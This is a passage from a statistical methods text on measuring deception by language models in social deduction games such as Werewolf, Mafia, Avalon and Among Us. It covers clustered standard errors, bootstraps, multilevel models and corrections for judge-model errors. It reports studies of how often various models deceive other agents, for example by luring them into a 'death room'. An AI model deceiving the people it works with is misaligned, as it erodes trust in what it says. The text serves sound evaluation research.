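| 5 matched pairs | 32 | 0.0625 |
| 6 matched pairs | 64 | 0.031 |
| 15 matched pairs | 32,768 | 0.00006 |

A comparison of three games with three others cannot reach significance, no matter how extreme the results are or how many statements each game contains. The 15 Avalon sessions would allow a very small p-value because the labels in each session can be swapped independently.

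The same test also gives a confidence interval for the true difference. The researcher subtracts a possible difference from each of A's results, repeats the test, and keeps every value that the test does not reject. In the example, this gives a 97% interval of −7 to 60 points, because 70 assignments cannot give exactly 95%. The t-test gives a narrower interval, 3 to 53 points, but it assumes a normal distribution, which cannot be checked with only four games per model.

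### Clustered standard errors

A clustered standard error keeps the statements as the data but measures uncertainty between games. With $n$ statements in total, where $y_{ig}$ is 1 if statement $i$ in game $g$ is deceptive and 0 if it is honest, the standard error of one model's rate is

$$\text{SE}_{\text{clustered}}=\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_g\Bigl(\sum_i(y_{ig}-\bar y)\Bigr)^2}.$$

At its overall rate of 67.5%, model A would make 20.25 deceptive statements in every game. Its four games differ from this by 3.75, 1.75, −0.25 and −5.25. The squares of these differences add up to 44.75, and dividing the square root, 6.69, by the 120 statements gives a standard error of 5.6 points. If the statements were independent, positive and negative errors would mostly cancel within each game, and the differences would be smaller. Miller writes the formula as the ordinary variance plus the products of errors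 for every pair of questions in the same cluster, which gives nearly the same result.

Miller calculated clustered and unclustered standard errors for Anthropic models on three benchmarks. The clustered standard error was 3.05 times as large on DROP, which has about 16 questions for each passage of text, and 1.88 times as large on MGSM, which asks each mathematics problem in ten languages. On RACE-H, which has three or four questions per passage, it was 1.10 times as large. This ratio is the square root of the design effect. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) reports average ratios of 1.4 to 2.1 in simulations of three combinations of cluster size and correlation.

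Clustered errors can be used directly in a regression, unlike the t-test on game averages, and the regression can adjust for things that vary within a game, such as the day on which a player made a statement. They also require no assumption about the pattern of dependence within a game. For example, Werewolf players who have just heard an accusation probably answer more alike than players on different days, and clustered errors allow for this without a model of it.

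The weakness of clustered errors is small numbers of games. The formula measures each game's distance from an average that includes the same game, so the distances are too short. With $G$ games of equal length, the variance comes out too small by a factor of $(G-1)/G$. The estimate is also uncertain in itself, and the usual multiplier of 1.96 ignores this. If game averages are normally distributed, the coverage of an uncorrected interval for one model's rate is easy to calculate:

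| Games | Coverage of a nominal 95% interval | Multiplier needed instead of 1.96 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 60% | 12.7 |
| 3 | 75% | 4.30 |
| 6 | 87% | 2.57 |
| 10 | 90% | 2.26 |
| 20 | 93% | 2.09 |
| 60 | 94% | 2.00 |

The basic correction is to multiply the variance by $G/(G-1)$ and take the critical value from the t-distribution with $G-1$ degrees of freedom. When all games have the same length, this gives exactly the t interval for game averages, so the clustered standard error has no advantage. Games of very different lengths need a more careful correction, often called CR2, which adjusts each game's residuals for its influence on the estimate and calculates the degrees of freedom from the design. The R package clubSandwich implements it.

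Another repair is the wild cluster bootstrap, which Cameron, Gelbach and Miller recommended to economists in 2008 for data with few clusters. (This is Douglas Miller, not the Miller who wrote on error bars for language models.) For the example, it works like this:

1. Assume that the models are equal, so that both deceive at the combined rate of 53.3%, and calculate how far each statement is from that rate.
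2. Toss a coin for each game. On tails, reverse the sign of every error in that game, then add the errors back to the common rate.
3. Calculate the difference between the models in the new data and divide it by its clustered standard error.
4. Repeat this for every pattern of coin tosses, or a few thousand of them. The p-value is the share of patterns that give a ratio at least as far from zero as the original one.

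The wild bootstrap keeps each game's errors together, which preserves the dependence within the game. With eight games, there are 256 patterns, and ten of them give a ratio at least as extreme as the observed 3.19, so p = 0.039. The test using the uncorrected clustered error gave p = 0.0014 because it compared the same ratio with a normal distribution. Like a permutation test, the wild bootstrap has too few patterns in very small samples. It also works poorly if one model has far fewer games than the other, and can then miss even large differences.

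### Resampling whole games

The *cluster bootstrap* draws games at random with replacement, keeping all the statements in each. In the example, each round draws four games from A's four and four from B's four, then calculates the difference between the models. After several thousand rounds, the middle 95% of the differences form the confidence interval. If the games are matched, the researcher draws seeds instead of individual games and keeps both models' games for each seed.

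This method suits statistics that have no simple formula for their standard error, such as a median or a correlation between deception and winning. Zhang and colleagues used it for their board games, with 5,000 resampling rounds for each game. They resampled whole matches because one player's high placement pushes the others down, and they recalculated all scores and ratings in every round.

With few games, the cluster bootstrap has the same problem as the uncorrected clustered error. In the example, its standard deviation is also 8.9 points. Drawing four games from four with replacement gives only 35 distinct samples, ignoring order, and playing more rounds of those games adds no information about other games. In the smaller of their two experiments on scaffolds, Zhang and colleagues had only six starting positions to resample in each of two board games. By the table above, an interval for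 either game alone would have about 87% coverage.

### Multilevel models

A multilevel model describes the dependence explicitly instead of only correcting for it. A model for deceptive statements in games against several opponents could be

$$\operatorname{logit}\Pr(y_{ig}=1)=\alpha+\beta x_g+u_g+v_{o(g)},$$

$$u_g\sim N(0,\sigma_u^2),\qquad v_o\sim N(0,\sigma_v^2).$$

The logit is the logarithm of the odds, and $x_g$ is 1 if model A plays game $g$ and 0 if model B does. The term $u_g$ raises or lowers the odds of deception for every statement in game $g$, and $v_{o(g)}$ does the same for every statement in games against the same opponent. The coefficient $\beta$ compares the two models, and $e^\beta$ is the odds ratio between them.

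The model can combine information from unbalanced schedules, where A and B have played different numbers of games against each opponent. It also estimates how much of the variation comes from games and how much from opponents, which helps in planning the next study. But it assumes that the effects of games and opponents are normally distributed and that all statements in a game are equally correlated. This version also assumes that every opponent affects A and B alike, so a claim about new opponents requires adding a term that lets $\beta$ vary by opponent.

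The odds ratio compares the models within a given kind of game. If games vary a lot, this ratio is further from 1 than the odds ratio between the models' overall rates, because the logit scale stretches differences near 0 and 100%. To report a difference in percentage points, a researcher should average each model's predicted rate over many simulated games and subtract one average from the other.

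Mandujano Reyes shows why the grouping terms in a statistical model must match the study design. In a test of six language models on 1,497 shared questions from 14 subjects, a statistical model with a term for each subject gave a standard error of 1.57 points for the difference between two language models. Adding a term for each question reduced it to 1.30, close to the 1.28 from a direct paired analysis. An analysis of matched deception games that repeat several scenarios likewise needs a term for each seed and each scenario, or it loses most of the benefit of matching.

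Fitting the model by maximum likelihood can fail without an obvious error. In an early version of one simulation, Mandujano Reyes fitted such a model to weakly clustered yes-or-no data, and the software estimated the variance between clusters as exactly zero. The model then treats the observations as independent. An estimate of zero is therefore a reason to use one value per game, because the statements may still be correlated.

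A Bayesian version avoids this by giving the standard deviations a prior distribution and averaging over their plausible values. For the model above, reasonable starting priors are normal distributions with standard deviation 1.5 for $\alpha$ and 1 for $\beta$, and the positive half of a normal distribution with standard deviation 1 for $\sigma_u$ and $\sigma_v$. The prior for $\beta$ puts 95% of its probability on odds ratios between 1/7 and 7.

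With few games, the prior for $\sigma_u$ strongly affects the width of the interval for $\beta$. A standard deviation estimated from two groups of four games has a 95% confidence interval from 0.64 to 2.2 times the estimate, so the data are consistent with both small and large differences between games. A prior that makes large differences improbable will give a narrower interval for $\beta$ than the t-test. This is an advantage if earlier games support the prior, but otherwise the extra precision comes only from an assumption.

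Several checks can show whether the priors are reasonable. The researcher should first simulate games from the priors alone. If $\sigma_u$ is 1 and the typical deception rate is 50%, for example, 95% of games have true rates between 12% and 88%. An intraclass correlation of 0.05 at the same typical rate corresponds to a $\sigma_u$ of about 0.45, with rates between 29% and 71%. After fitting the model, the researcher simulates new data from it and checks whether deception rates vary as much between games as they do in the real data. Refitting with the prior scales halved and doubled shows how much the conclusion depends on the priors. The most thorough check is to simulate the planned study many times with a known $\beta$ and count how often the interval contains it.

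### How the methods compare in tests

Bowyer and colleagues tested clustered data with 2, 6, 20 and 60 clusters of five questions each. In their simulation, a model has an overall success rate $\theta$ and a separate rate $\theta_t$ for each cluster:

$$d\sim\text{Gamma}(1,1),\quad\theta\sim\text{Beta}(1,1),\quad\theta_t\sim\text{Beta}(d\theta,\,d(1-\theta)).$$

The larger $d$ is, the closer the clusters' rates are to the overall rate. Normal intervals with ordinary standard errors contained the true rate too rarely, as did those with clustered standard errors when there were few clusters. Only a Bayesian model with the same structure as the simulation had the right coverage at every size.

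As in the simulations without clusters, the priors matched the data, which guarantees good average coverage. The clustering was also much stronger than in the Avalon messages, with an intraclass correlation of $1/(1+d)$, which averages about 0.6. Most importantly, Bowyer and colleagues used normal multipliers for the clustered intervals and wrote that they knew of no readily available non-Bayesian method tailored to such data, although the t-distribution and the wild cluster bootstrap were both available. The simulation therefore shows that uncorrected clustered errors fail with few clusters, but it does not show that a Bayesian model is better than a corrected interval.

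*Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation*, a 2026 workshop paper at the International Conference on Machine Learning, compares four methods on real results from question-answering benchmarks and an agent benchmark. Ordinary intervals and a bootstrap that resamples single items gave biased estimates of performance, which could lead to false claims of a difference between models. The cluster bootstrap accounted for the hierarchical structure, but its estimates changed substantially with the amount of data. Hierarchical Bayesian models (multilevel models with priors) were the most stable on the agent benchmark. Their estimates of the effect of reasoning were four times less sensitive to the amount of data than the cluster bootstrap's.

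Stability matters less than accuracy, since a prior pulls estimates from small samples towards the same central value and would make them vary less even if that value were wrong. The result still matters for deception games, where researchers often have to draw conclusions from the first few dozen games. Researchers can use the paper's models through HiBayES, an open-source package that the UK AI Security Institute introduced in 2025.

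### Skeptical agents in Four Bridges

One result from Four Bridges shows that correlation within a game can also be negative. Casey and colleagues looked at 79 runs, each with three uninformed agents (237 in total), in which the informed agent honestly warned the others about the death room. Of the uninformed agents who voiced skepticism about the warning, 44% entered the death room, compared with 21% of the other uninformed agents.

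The published percentages imply that about 54 of 123 skeptical agents entered, and about 24 of the 114 others. If all 237 agents were independent, the difference of 23 percentage points would have a 95% interval from 11 to 34 points and a p-value of about 0.0002. But the three agents in a run heard the same warning, talked to each other and competed for the same rooms.

This problem arises only when the analysis pools different models from the same run. It does not affect the results for a single model, because every run has four different models and each model's observations therefore come from separate runs. Casey and colleagues could therefore use ordinary Wilson intervals for each model's rate of skepticism, such as Claude Opus 5's 84%. Comparing one model's skeptical and trusting appearances also compares separate runs.

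If 33% of agents entered the death room independently, at least one would enter in about 70% of runs, but at least one entered in 88% of honest runs. With about 78 entries in 79 runs, the typical run had exactly one. These figures imply an intraclass correlation of about −0.3. The correlation is negative because the scoring rewards each of the four agents for having a room to itself, so one of them ends up in the death room.

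Within a run, one agent's entry makes another's less likely, so the usual standard error is too large for the overall entry rate and about 15% too small for a comparison of agents in the same run. The pooled comparison of skeptical and trusting agents mixes differences within runs and between runs, so the totals don't show whether its p-value is too small or too large. The difference between runs is also hard to interpret because, for instance, a vague warning could both provoke more skepticism and give agents less reason to avoid the room.

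A test within runs removes everything that the three agents share. It asks whether the agents who entered the death room were skeptical more often than a random choice from the same run would be. If $s$ of the three agents were skeptical and $k$ entered, the expected number of skeptical entrants is $ks/3$. Only runs with both skeptical and trusting agents, and with one or two entrants, provide information. Each of these $R$ runs has a variance of 2/9, so the test statistic is

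$$z=\frac{O-E}{\sqrt{2R/9}},$$

where $O$ is the observed number of skeptical entrants in these runs and $E$ is the sum of the expected numbers. A permutation test that shuffles the skeptical labels within each run gives an exact version, and conditional logistic regression extends it to several explanatory variables.

The published totals do not show how many runs are informative, but it would be about 50 of the 79 if skeptical agents were spread over the runs at random. With that many informative runs, if a skeptical agent was twice as likely as a trusting one in the same run to be the one who entered, the expected $z$ would be about 2.2 (p = 0.025), and the test would reach significance only about 60% of the time. The association may well be real, but the evidence for it within runs is probably much weaker than p = 0.0002 suggests.

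The test within runs does not remove differences between the three models. Some models could be both more skeptical and more likely to enter the death room for unrelated reasons. Casey and colleagues give counts by model for a slightly larger group, the 323 agents who received a warning from anyone and then voted. In this group, skeptical agents had 3.1 times the odds of trusting agents of entering the room they were warned about. The Mantel–Haenszel method, which compares skeptical and trusting agents within each model and takes a weighted average over models, gives an odds ratio of 3.2. Differences between models therefore do not explain the association. However, skepticism made no difference for GPT-5.6 Sol, and skeptical GPT-5.6 Terra agents entered slightly less often than trusting ones.

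Skepticism could also be a result of the plan instead of a cause of the outcome, if agents whom the others had already assigned to the death room were more inclined to argue. But Casey and colleagues found only 15 such agents among the 237, and 20% of them were skeptical, compared with 54% of the rest.

How far the result generalizes depends on which models gave the warnings. Of the 80 honest runs, 45 had GPT-5.6 Terra as the informed agent, 20 had GPT-5.6 Luna, and the remaining 15 had one of three other models. The run is the right cluster for a claim about how agents respond to these particular models, but a claim about honest warnings from language models in general requires clustering by informed model. That leaves only five clusters, one of which contains more than half of the runs, and no correction to the standard error can make up for that.

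## Comparing deception scores and allowing for errors by the judge

Deception scores come in three main forms. A judge may label each statement as deceptive or honest, and the score is the share labeled deceptive in each game. A judge may also rate what a player says on an ordered scale, such as 0 to 3. The third form is how accurately a detector identifies the deceivers after reading the game. Because scores within a game are correlated, the tests in the table compare one value per game.

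| Score | Value for each game | Suitable tests |
|---|---|---|
| Share of statements labelled deceptive | The share | Welch's t-test; permutation test if games are few |
| Many ordered ratings per game | The average rating | Welch's t-test; permutation test if games are few |
| One ordered rating per game | The rating | Brunner–Munzel test or ordinal regression |
| Detector finds a deceiver or not | Yes or no | The tests for win rates, such as Boschloo's |
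| Detector finds 0, 1 or 2 of two deceivers | The count | Permutation test or ordinal regression |

### Tests of means and tests of ranks

Welch's t-test checks whether two models have the same mean score. It uses the formula given earlier for game averages, but estimates the degrees of freedom from the data. The older Student's t-test assumes equal variances, which can give misleading p-values when one model has fewer games and more variable scores. A permutation test of means has a similar weakness, because shuffling the labels assumes that the two models' scores have the same distribution, not just the same mean. Using Welch's $t$ as the test statistic instead of the raw difference in means largely solves this.

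The Mann–Whitney test uses only the order of the scores. It takes every pair of games, one from each model, and counts how often model A's score is higher, with ties counting half. If the models are equal, the count should be about half the number of pairs.

Tests that compare means and tests that compare ranks can give opposite results. Suppose model A deceives in about 10% of its statements in six games out of ten and in about 90% in the other four, while model B deceives in about 25% of its statements in every game. A has the higher mean, 42% against 25%, but if we pick a random game from each model, B is more deceptive 60% of the time. With 100 games per model, A is significantly more deceptive by Welch's test (p < 0.001), while B is significantly more deceptive by the Mann–Whitney test (p = 0.015). Both results are correct, because the means measure how many deceptive statements a model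 makes overall, while the ranks show which model deceives more in a typical game.

The Mann–Whitney p-value in this example is also too small, because the test calculates its standard error as if the two distributions were identical. This gives a standard error of 4.1 percentage points for the 60%. The Brunner–Munzel test estimates the same 60% but allows the distributions to differ, which gives a standard error of 4.9 points and a p-value of 0.045. That makes it the better rank test when one model's scores vary more than the other's, though with fewer than about ten games per model it needs a permutation version.

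For ordered ratings, a mean treats every step on the scale as equally large. If all of A's games get a 1, and B's games get 0 and 3 equally often, B has the higher mean, 1.5 against 1. But if the top category deserved less than 2 on the same scale, A's mean would be higher. Ordinal regression avoids choosing these distances. Its usual form, the proportional-odds model, is

$$\operatorname{logit}\Pr(Y\ge k)=\alpha_k+\beta x,\qquad k=1,2,3,$$

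where $x$ is 1 for model A and 0 for model B. The thresholds $\alpha_k$ absorb the spacing of the scale, and $e^\beta$ is the odds ratio for getting a rating of at least $k$. Without other variables, the test of $\beta$ is nearly the same as the Mann–Whitney test, but the regression can adjust for opponents or scenarios. It assumes that the odds ratio is the same at every threshold. In the example that is false, since A gets at least a 1 more often than B but never gets a 2, so a researcher should look at the full distribution of ratings before fitting the model.

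### A detector on model and human games of Mafia

Kao and colleagues ran a detector on Mafia transcripts. It found at least one of the two mafiosi in 52.3% of the model transcripts and 58.6% of the human ones, and it found both in 8.1% of the model transcripts and 12.6% of the human ones. They concluded that language models deceive better than humans, but reported no significance test.

Because these averages include a transcript for each day, longer games count more. Even if all 198 transcripts were independent, the difference of 6.4 points would have a p-value of about 0.37. Analyzing each day separately leaves one transcript per game. The table gives the results for finding at least one mafioso, with Newcombe's interval for the difference.

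| Transcript up to | Model games | Human games | Human minus model, 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | 11 of 35 (31%) | 13 of 28 (46%) | −9 to 37 points |
| Day 2 | 18 of 35 (51%) | 16 of 28 (57%) | −18 to 28 points |
| Day 3 | 22 of 32 (69%) | 17 of 23 (74%) | −19 to 27 points |
| Day 4 | 7 of 9 (78%) | 5 of 8 (63%) | −51 to 25 points |

No row shows a clear difference, and the direction reverses on day 4, although Kao and colleagues call the result consistent regardless of the day. On day 1, the detector found a mafioso in fewer of the model games than the 37.8% expected from random guessing, although they say it always beat chance. The human games had slightly fewer players, which raises the chance rate to 40.3% and accounts for 2.5 of the 6.4 points. Detecting a true difference of 6.4 points would take nearly 1,000 games of each kind.

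The detector may also be more accurate on model transcripts than on human ones, or the reverse, and more games would not fix this. The model games averaged 269 utterances of 110 words, and the human games 73 utterances of six words. Kao and colleagues reply that the detector's accuracy rose when it was given more days of a game, so long transcripts did not overwhelm it. That shows that extra days help, but not that the detector would be equally accurate on two equally good liars who write so differently.

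### Word counts in Chinese Werewolf

Cui and colleagues analyzed 5,404 utterances. Their main comparison uses 3,185 of these, 1,394 by ordinary wolves and 1,791 by ordinary villagers. It leaves out players with special roles because their duties, such as reporting an inspection, change what they talk about. The researchers use a custom dictionary to count 12 kinds of words per 100 words or so of text.

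The largest rank-based difference was for emotional intensifiers, with a rank-biserial correlation of 0.145. This number is the probability that a random wolf utterance scores higher than a random villager utterance, minus the probability of the reverse. If ties count as half, the wolf's utterance scores higher 57% of the time. Here too, the largest difference in means was for a different feature, references to other players (+0.147 per 100 words, compared with +0.139 for intensifiers).

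In the analysis of means, Cui and colleagues clustered the standard errors by game to allow for correlation among utterances from the same game, and 150 games are enough for that method to work well. They also adjusted for the model and utterance length. The interval for intensifiers, 0.108 to 0.169, is far from zero.

The meaning of the score is much less certain. Nearly the whole difference comes from one word, *tai* ("too"), as in "too much of a coincidence". Without it, the coefficient falls to 0.002 and its interval includes zero. Three people also rated 392 of the utterances from 0 to 3 for emotional emphasis and other traits. Their emotion ratings correlated with the word count at only 0.157. Their ratings did differ between the roles on four traits, most strongly on disproportionate defensive explanation (+0.417). Cui and colleagues analyzed the mean of the three ratings, which assumes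 that the steps on the scale are equal. They had also chosen most of the traits partly because an earlier analysis showed a difference between the roles. Nobody checked whether any utterance was a lie, so these results concern how wolves talk and cannot show how often they deceive.

### Types of deception in Among Us

Milkowski ran 100 games in each of 11 configurations, with Llama 3.2 in every seat. Gemini sorted deceptive utterances into equivocation (vague or evasive statements), falsification and concealment, with a fourth category for unusable text. Equivocation made up 93.4% of the total in winning games and 90.5% in losing ones, while falsification made up 1.7% and 2.3%. A chi-squared test compared the counts in each category with those expected if the mix were the same for both outcomes. Theståtistic was 4.42 with three degrees of freedom (p = 0.22).

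The paper does not define the unit counted in this test. If the test used the published percentages, it covered at most about 2,700 items, although the corpus has 34,882 valid utterances. If the items are utterances, those from the same game share one outcome, but the test treats them as independent. Milkowski reports no adjustment for this. Dividing the statistic by the design effect gives a rough correction, and a design effect of 1.5 would raise the p-value to about 0.40. Ignoring the dependence probably did not produce a false positive, because the test was not significant even without the correction. But neither p-value shows that the type of deception makes no difference to the outcome.

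Pooling the configurations could also create a false link between speech and winning or hide a real one, because adding impostors makes an impostor win more likely and may change how players talk. A better test would calculate the share of equivocation in each game and shuffle the outcomes only among games with the same configuration.

The check on Gemini's labels was also small, covering 50 random utterances. Gemini agreed with human coders 86% of the time, more than the 73% agreement between the two coders. But only 2.2% of the labels are falsification, so 50 utterances would contain about one example, too few to show whether Gemini recognizes an outright lie. Milkowski also ran Gemini three times and got identical labels for 87.2% of utterances, but Gemini could make the same mistake in every run.

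### Correcting a rate for the judge's errors

A judge's errors matter in two ways. Its *sensitivity* is the share of deceptive statements that it labels deceptive, and its *specificity* is the share of honest statements that it labels honest. If a model's true deception rate is $\theta$, the judge will label as deceptive a share

$$p=\theta\times\text{sensitivity}+(1-\theta)\times(1-\text{specificity}).$$

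The first term counts the deceptive statements it catches, the second the honest ones it wrongly flags. Solving for $\theta$ gives

$$\theta=\frac{p+\text{specificity}-1}{\text{sensitivity}+\text{specificity}-1}.$$

Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978, and epidemiologists have used it since then to estimate how common a disease is when the test for it is imperfect. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends it when the judge is a language model, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the same derivation.

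Suppose a judge labels 30% of model A's statements and 20% of model B's as deceptive, with a sensitivity of 0.8 and a specificity of 0.9 for both. The corrected rates are 0.2/0.7 = 28.6% and 0.1/0.7 = 14.3%. To check A's rate, take 1,000 of its statements, of which 286 are deceptive. The judge flags 229 of these and 71 of the 714 honest ones, for a total of 300, or 30%. The correction barely changes A's rate, but it widens the gap between the models from 10 points to 14.3.

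If the specificity is 0.95 for B only, B's rate becomes 0.15/0.75 = 20%, and the gap falls to 8.6 points. If the judge also catches only 55% of B's deceptive statements, perhaps because B lies more subtly, B's rate becomes 30% and B is the more deceptive model.

The denominator of the formula is *Youden's J*, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses. When the judge makes the same errors on both models, the observed difference is J times the true difference, so it is smaller but has the same direction. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) argues that such errors cancel in a comparison, which is correct for the direction of the difference but not for its size. A test on the raw labels is still valid when the errors are the same for both models, but it has less power than it would with a perfect judge.

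Kaplan compares a model with a retrained version of itself, so equal judge errors are more plausible than they would be for models from two different companies. Kaplan also runs a null test, comparing two independent samples from the same model to check that the measured difference is about zero. Deception studies could use the same test to check whether their error bars are realistic, but it would not detect judge errors that differ between models.

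Some judges in deception games have a very low J (sensitivity plus specificity minus 1). Cui and colleagues had five language models guess from a single utterance whether the speaker was a wolf or a villager. They used 240 utterances of each kind, so accuracy is the average of sensitivity and specificity, and the models' accuracies of 60.8% to 70.2% correspond to a J of 0.22 to 0.40. In WOLF, where the players judge each other, Agarwal and colleagues report an accuracy of 52%, with 71% to 73% of flagged statements deceptive by the speaker's own account. Since speakers marked 69.4% of all statements as deceptive, those figures imply a J of only about 0.04 to 0.08. Correcting for the judge's errors divides the margin of error by J, so a J of 0.06 would make the margin about 17 times as wide.

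### Uncertainty from the validation sample

Nobody knows a judge's sensitivity and specificity exactly. Researchers estimate them from a validation sample, a set of statements that people have labelled too. With $n$ independent statements labelled by the judge, and $m_1$ deceptive and $m_0$ honest statements in the validation sample, the variance of the corrected rate is approximately

$$\frac{1}{J^2}\left[\frac{p(1-p)}{n}+\frac{\theta^2\,\text{se}(1-\text{se})}{m_1}+\frac{(1-\theta)^2\,\text{sp}(1-\text{sp})}{m_0}\right],$$

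where se is sensitivity and sp is specificity. Only the first term shrinks when the judge labels more statements.

The table shows this applied to models A and B. Each model has 500 independent statements, or a larger number of correlated statements with the same effective sample size, and a validation sample of 50 deceptive and 50 honest statements.

| Analysis | Difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
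| Raw labels | 10.0 points | 5 to 15 |
| Corrected, judge's errors known exactly | 14.3 points | 7 to 22 |
| Corrected, validation samples pooled | 14.3 points | 6 to 22 |
| Corrected, separate validation for each model | 14.3 points | −2 to 30 |
| Separate validation, specificity 0.95 for B | 8.6 points | −5 to 23 |

Pooling the validation samples gives a much narrower interval because an error in the estimated specificity then moves both models' rates in the same direction. But pooling assumes that the judge has the same error rates on both models, and these samples are too small to check that. Detecting a difference between specificities of 0.90 and 0.95 with 80% power would take about 430 honest statements from each model.

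The choice of statements to label also matters. For model B, uncertainty in specificity contributes about 20 times as much variance as uncertainty in sensitivity, because most of the model's statements are honest. The best split of 100 labels would be about 18 deceptive and 82 honest statements. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* proposes choosing the split adaptively to shorten the interval.

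The formula for the variance is an approximation that can fail in small samples, and it takes no account of games. A bootstrap can handle both. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used one in a study of reviews of scientific papers, where GPT-5.4 judged whether pairs of comments made a similar point. Its validation sample gave a sensitivity of 61/70 and a specificity of 91/94. For deception games, the same procedure would be:

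1. Draw whole games with replacement and recalculate the share of statements that the judge labels deceptive.
2. Draw a new sensitivity and a new specificity from binomial distributions with the observed rates and sample sizes.
3. Put the three numbers into the correction formula.
4. Repeat this 10,000 times and take the middle 95% of the results.

To compare two models, the researcher does this for both in every round and subtracts one corrected rate from the other.

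The second step fails if the judge made no errors in the validation sample, since every draw then gives 100%. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) avoids this by drawing from Beta distributions, which allow for errors that a small sample missed. Correcting two conditions of an experiment separately gave an interval of −14.6 to 19.7 points for the difference between them, too wide to show which was higher. The paper also counts how many labels would have to change for a difference to vanish. For the same two conditions, as rated by a language model, it was 21 of 600. This count takes a minute and needs no human labels.

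### Different errors for different models

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) examines what happens when researchers measure a judge's errors on one model and use them to correct another model's score. In simulations where the true difference between the models was 5 points and the judge's J was 0.3 on the first model, the correction grew worse as the judge became more accurate on the second. When J was 0.6 on the second model, the corrected difference was further from the truth than the raw one.

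The same happened with real data. Two judges, Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B, marked the answers that Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B gave to biology questions. Mistral Large had a J of 0.09 on Gemma 3's answers and 0.38 on Qwen's, while Gemma 4 had 0.18 and 0.53. In one subject, a comparison that used the same error rates for both models gave a confidently negative difference, although the true difference was positive. On mathematics questions, the judges' J values were higher and closer together, and the estimates were better. These questions have known answers, so the size of the problem could be quite different in deception games, but differences in how models lie are a reason to expect it there too.

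Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model, along with the difference and its interval. The interval must include zero before a comparison can use the same error rates for both models, but this does not prove that the rates are equal. Every comparison therefore needs some human labels for each model, at least until a judge has a record of similar error rates on those models.

Researchers who have such labels can often do better than the correction formula. A method called PPI++, one form of prediction-powered inference, starts from the human labels and uses the judge only to adjust them:

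$$\hat\theta=\bar Y+\lambda\,(\hat p_{\text{all}}-\hat p_{\text{val}}).$$

Here $\bar Y$ is the deception rate in the validation sample according to human labels, $\hat p_{\text{val}}$ is the judge's rate on the same statements, and $\hat p_{\text{all}}$ is its rate on the much larger set without human labels. Suppose people label 100 random statements by model A and find 27% deceptive, while the judge labels 31% of the same 100 and 30% of 500 others as deceptive. The validation sample seems to contain slightly too many suspicious statements, so with $\lambda=0.57$ the estimate drops from 27% to 26.4%. The method uses the $\lambda$ that minimizes the variance, which is close to zero if the judge is poor, so a poor judge's labels barely affect the estimate.

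For model A's error rates, PPI++ has a margin of error of about ±7 points in this design. The 100 human labels alone give ±9 and the correction formula gives ±11, so using the formula would be worse than ignoring the judge. The formula ignores how common deception is in the validation sample. This makes sense when that frequency is uninformative, for instance because the researchers chose to collect equal numbers of deceptive and honest statements. In Fiedler's simulations, PPI++ also kept coverage close to 95% across the range of J, while the formula with shared error rates did not.

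A different problem is to show that one model's deception rate is below some limit. In *Noisy but Valid*, Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026) convert the limit into the rate that the judge would report, then lower it to allow for uncertainty in the test and validation samples. With a limit of 25% and the error rates above, a model at the limit would have an observed rate of 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.25 = 27.5%. If the judge's error rates were known exactly, an observed rate below 24.2% in 500 statements would be enough at the 5% level. If they were estimated from 50 deceptive and 50 honest statements, the observed rate would have to be below 20.9%. Model B, at 20%, narrowly passes. Feng and colleagues tested the method on toxic comments, hate speech and unsafe answers. The method assumes independent observations, so a study of games would need to use one result per game or widen the margin.

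### The human check in Four Bridges

In Four Bridges, Casey and colleagues used a panel of three judge models. The categories derived from the judges' labels were unanimous in 346 of 392 runs (88%). This suggests that the rubric is clear, but judges that make the same mistakes would also agree. The categories were not unanimous in the other 46 runs, an average of about six per model. That is slightly more than the difference between GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, which is only five deceptive runs out of 49.

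Three people also classified 24 runs, three for each informed model, as honest, mixed or deceptive. They agreed with the pipeline on 21, 23 and 21 runs, and Casey and colleagues report the average as 91%. The sample size is 24, not 72, because all three people read the same runs. Agreement on 21 of 24 runs has a Wilson interval from 69% to 96%. Because deception is common in this game, a classifier that called every run deceptive would probably agree with people on about 17 of the 24.

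Sensitivity and specificity are even less certain than overall agreement. The pipeline classed 285 of the 392 runs as deceptive and 107 as honest or mixed, so a sample of 24 should contain about 17 deceptive runs and 7 others. Even if the pipeline were right about all seven runs without deception, its specificity could be as low as 65%. If its sensitivity were 95%, GPT-5.6 Luna's observed rate of 49% would correspond to a true rate of 52% with perfect specificity and 23% with a specificity of 65%. GLM-5.2's observed rate of 78% would correspond to true rates of 82% and 71%. If specificity could differ between the models, the true gap could be anything from 19 to 58 points, compared with the observed 29, before counting sampling error.

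The check covers three runs per model. Getting all three right is compatible with an accuracy of 44%, so the sample is too small to show whether error rates are equal across models. There is some reason to think they differ. Casey and colleagues trace most of the disagreements to two rules, one about who first proposed a plan and one that classifies a run as mixed if the agent deceives and then gives a warning. The second rule matters for Claude Sonnet 5, which has 12 mixed runs, but hardly at all for Grok 4.6, which has none.

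The human labels are also imperfect. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for what chance would produce, was 0.76 for the three broad classes and 0.71 for the detailed categories. By convention, values between 0.667 and 0.8 support only tentative conclusions. People also used the same rubric as the pipeline, so their agreement cannot show that the rubric is right to count silence, for example, as deception.

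Correcting for the judge's errors can give impossible rates when the measured rate is close to 0 or 100%. GPT-5.6 Terra deceived in 3 of 49 runs, or 6%. If the judge's specificity were 90%, the corrected rate would be negative, and even if it were 94%, false positives could account for all three runs. A rate of 100% for Claude Opus 5 would be corrected to more than 100% with any sensitivity below 100%. The usual remedy is to cut the estimate off at 0 or 100%, but an impossible rate also suggests that the assumed error rates are wrong for that model. For example, a judge with a sensitivity of 90% would have less than a 1% chance of labelling all 49 runs of an always-deceptive model as deceptive.

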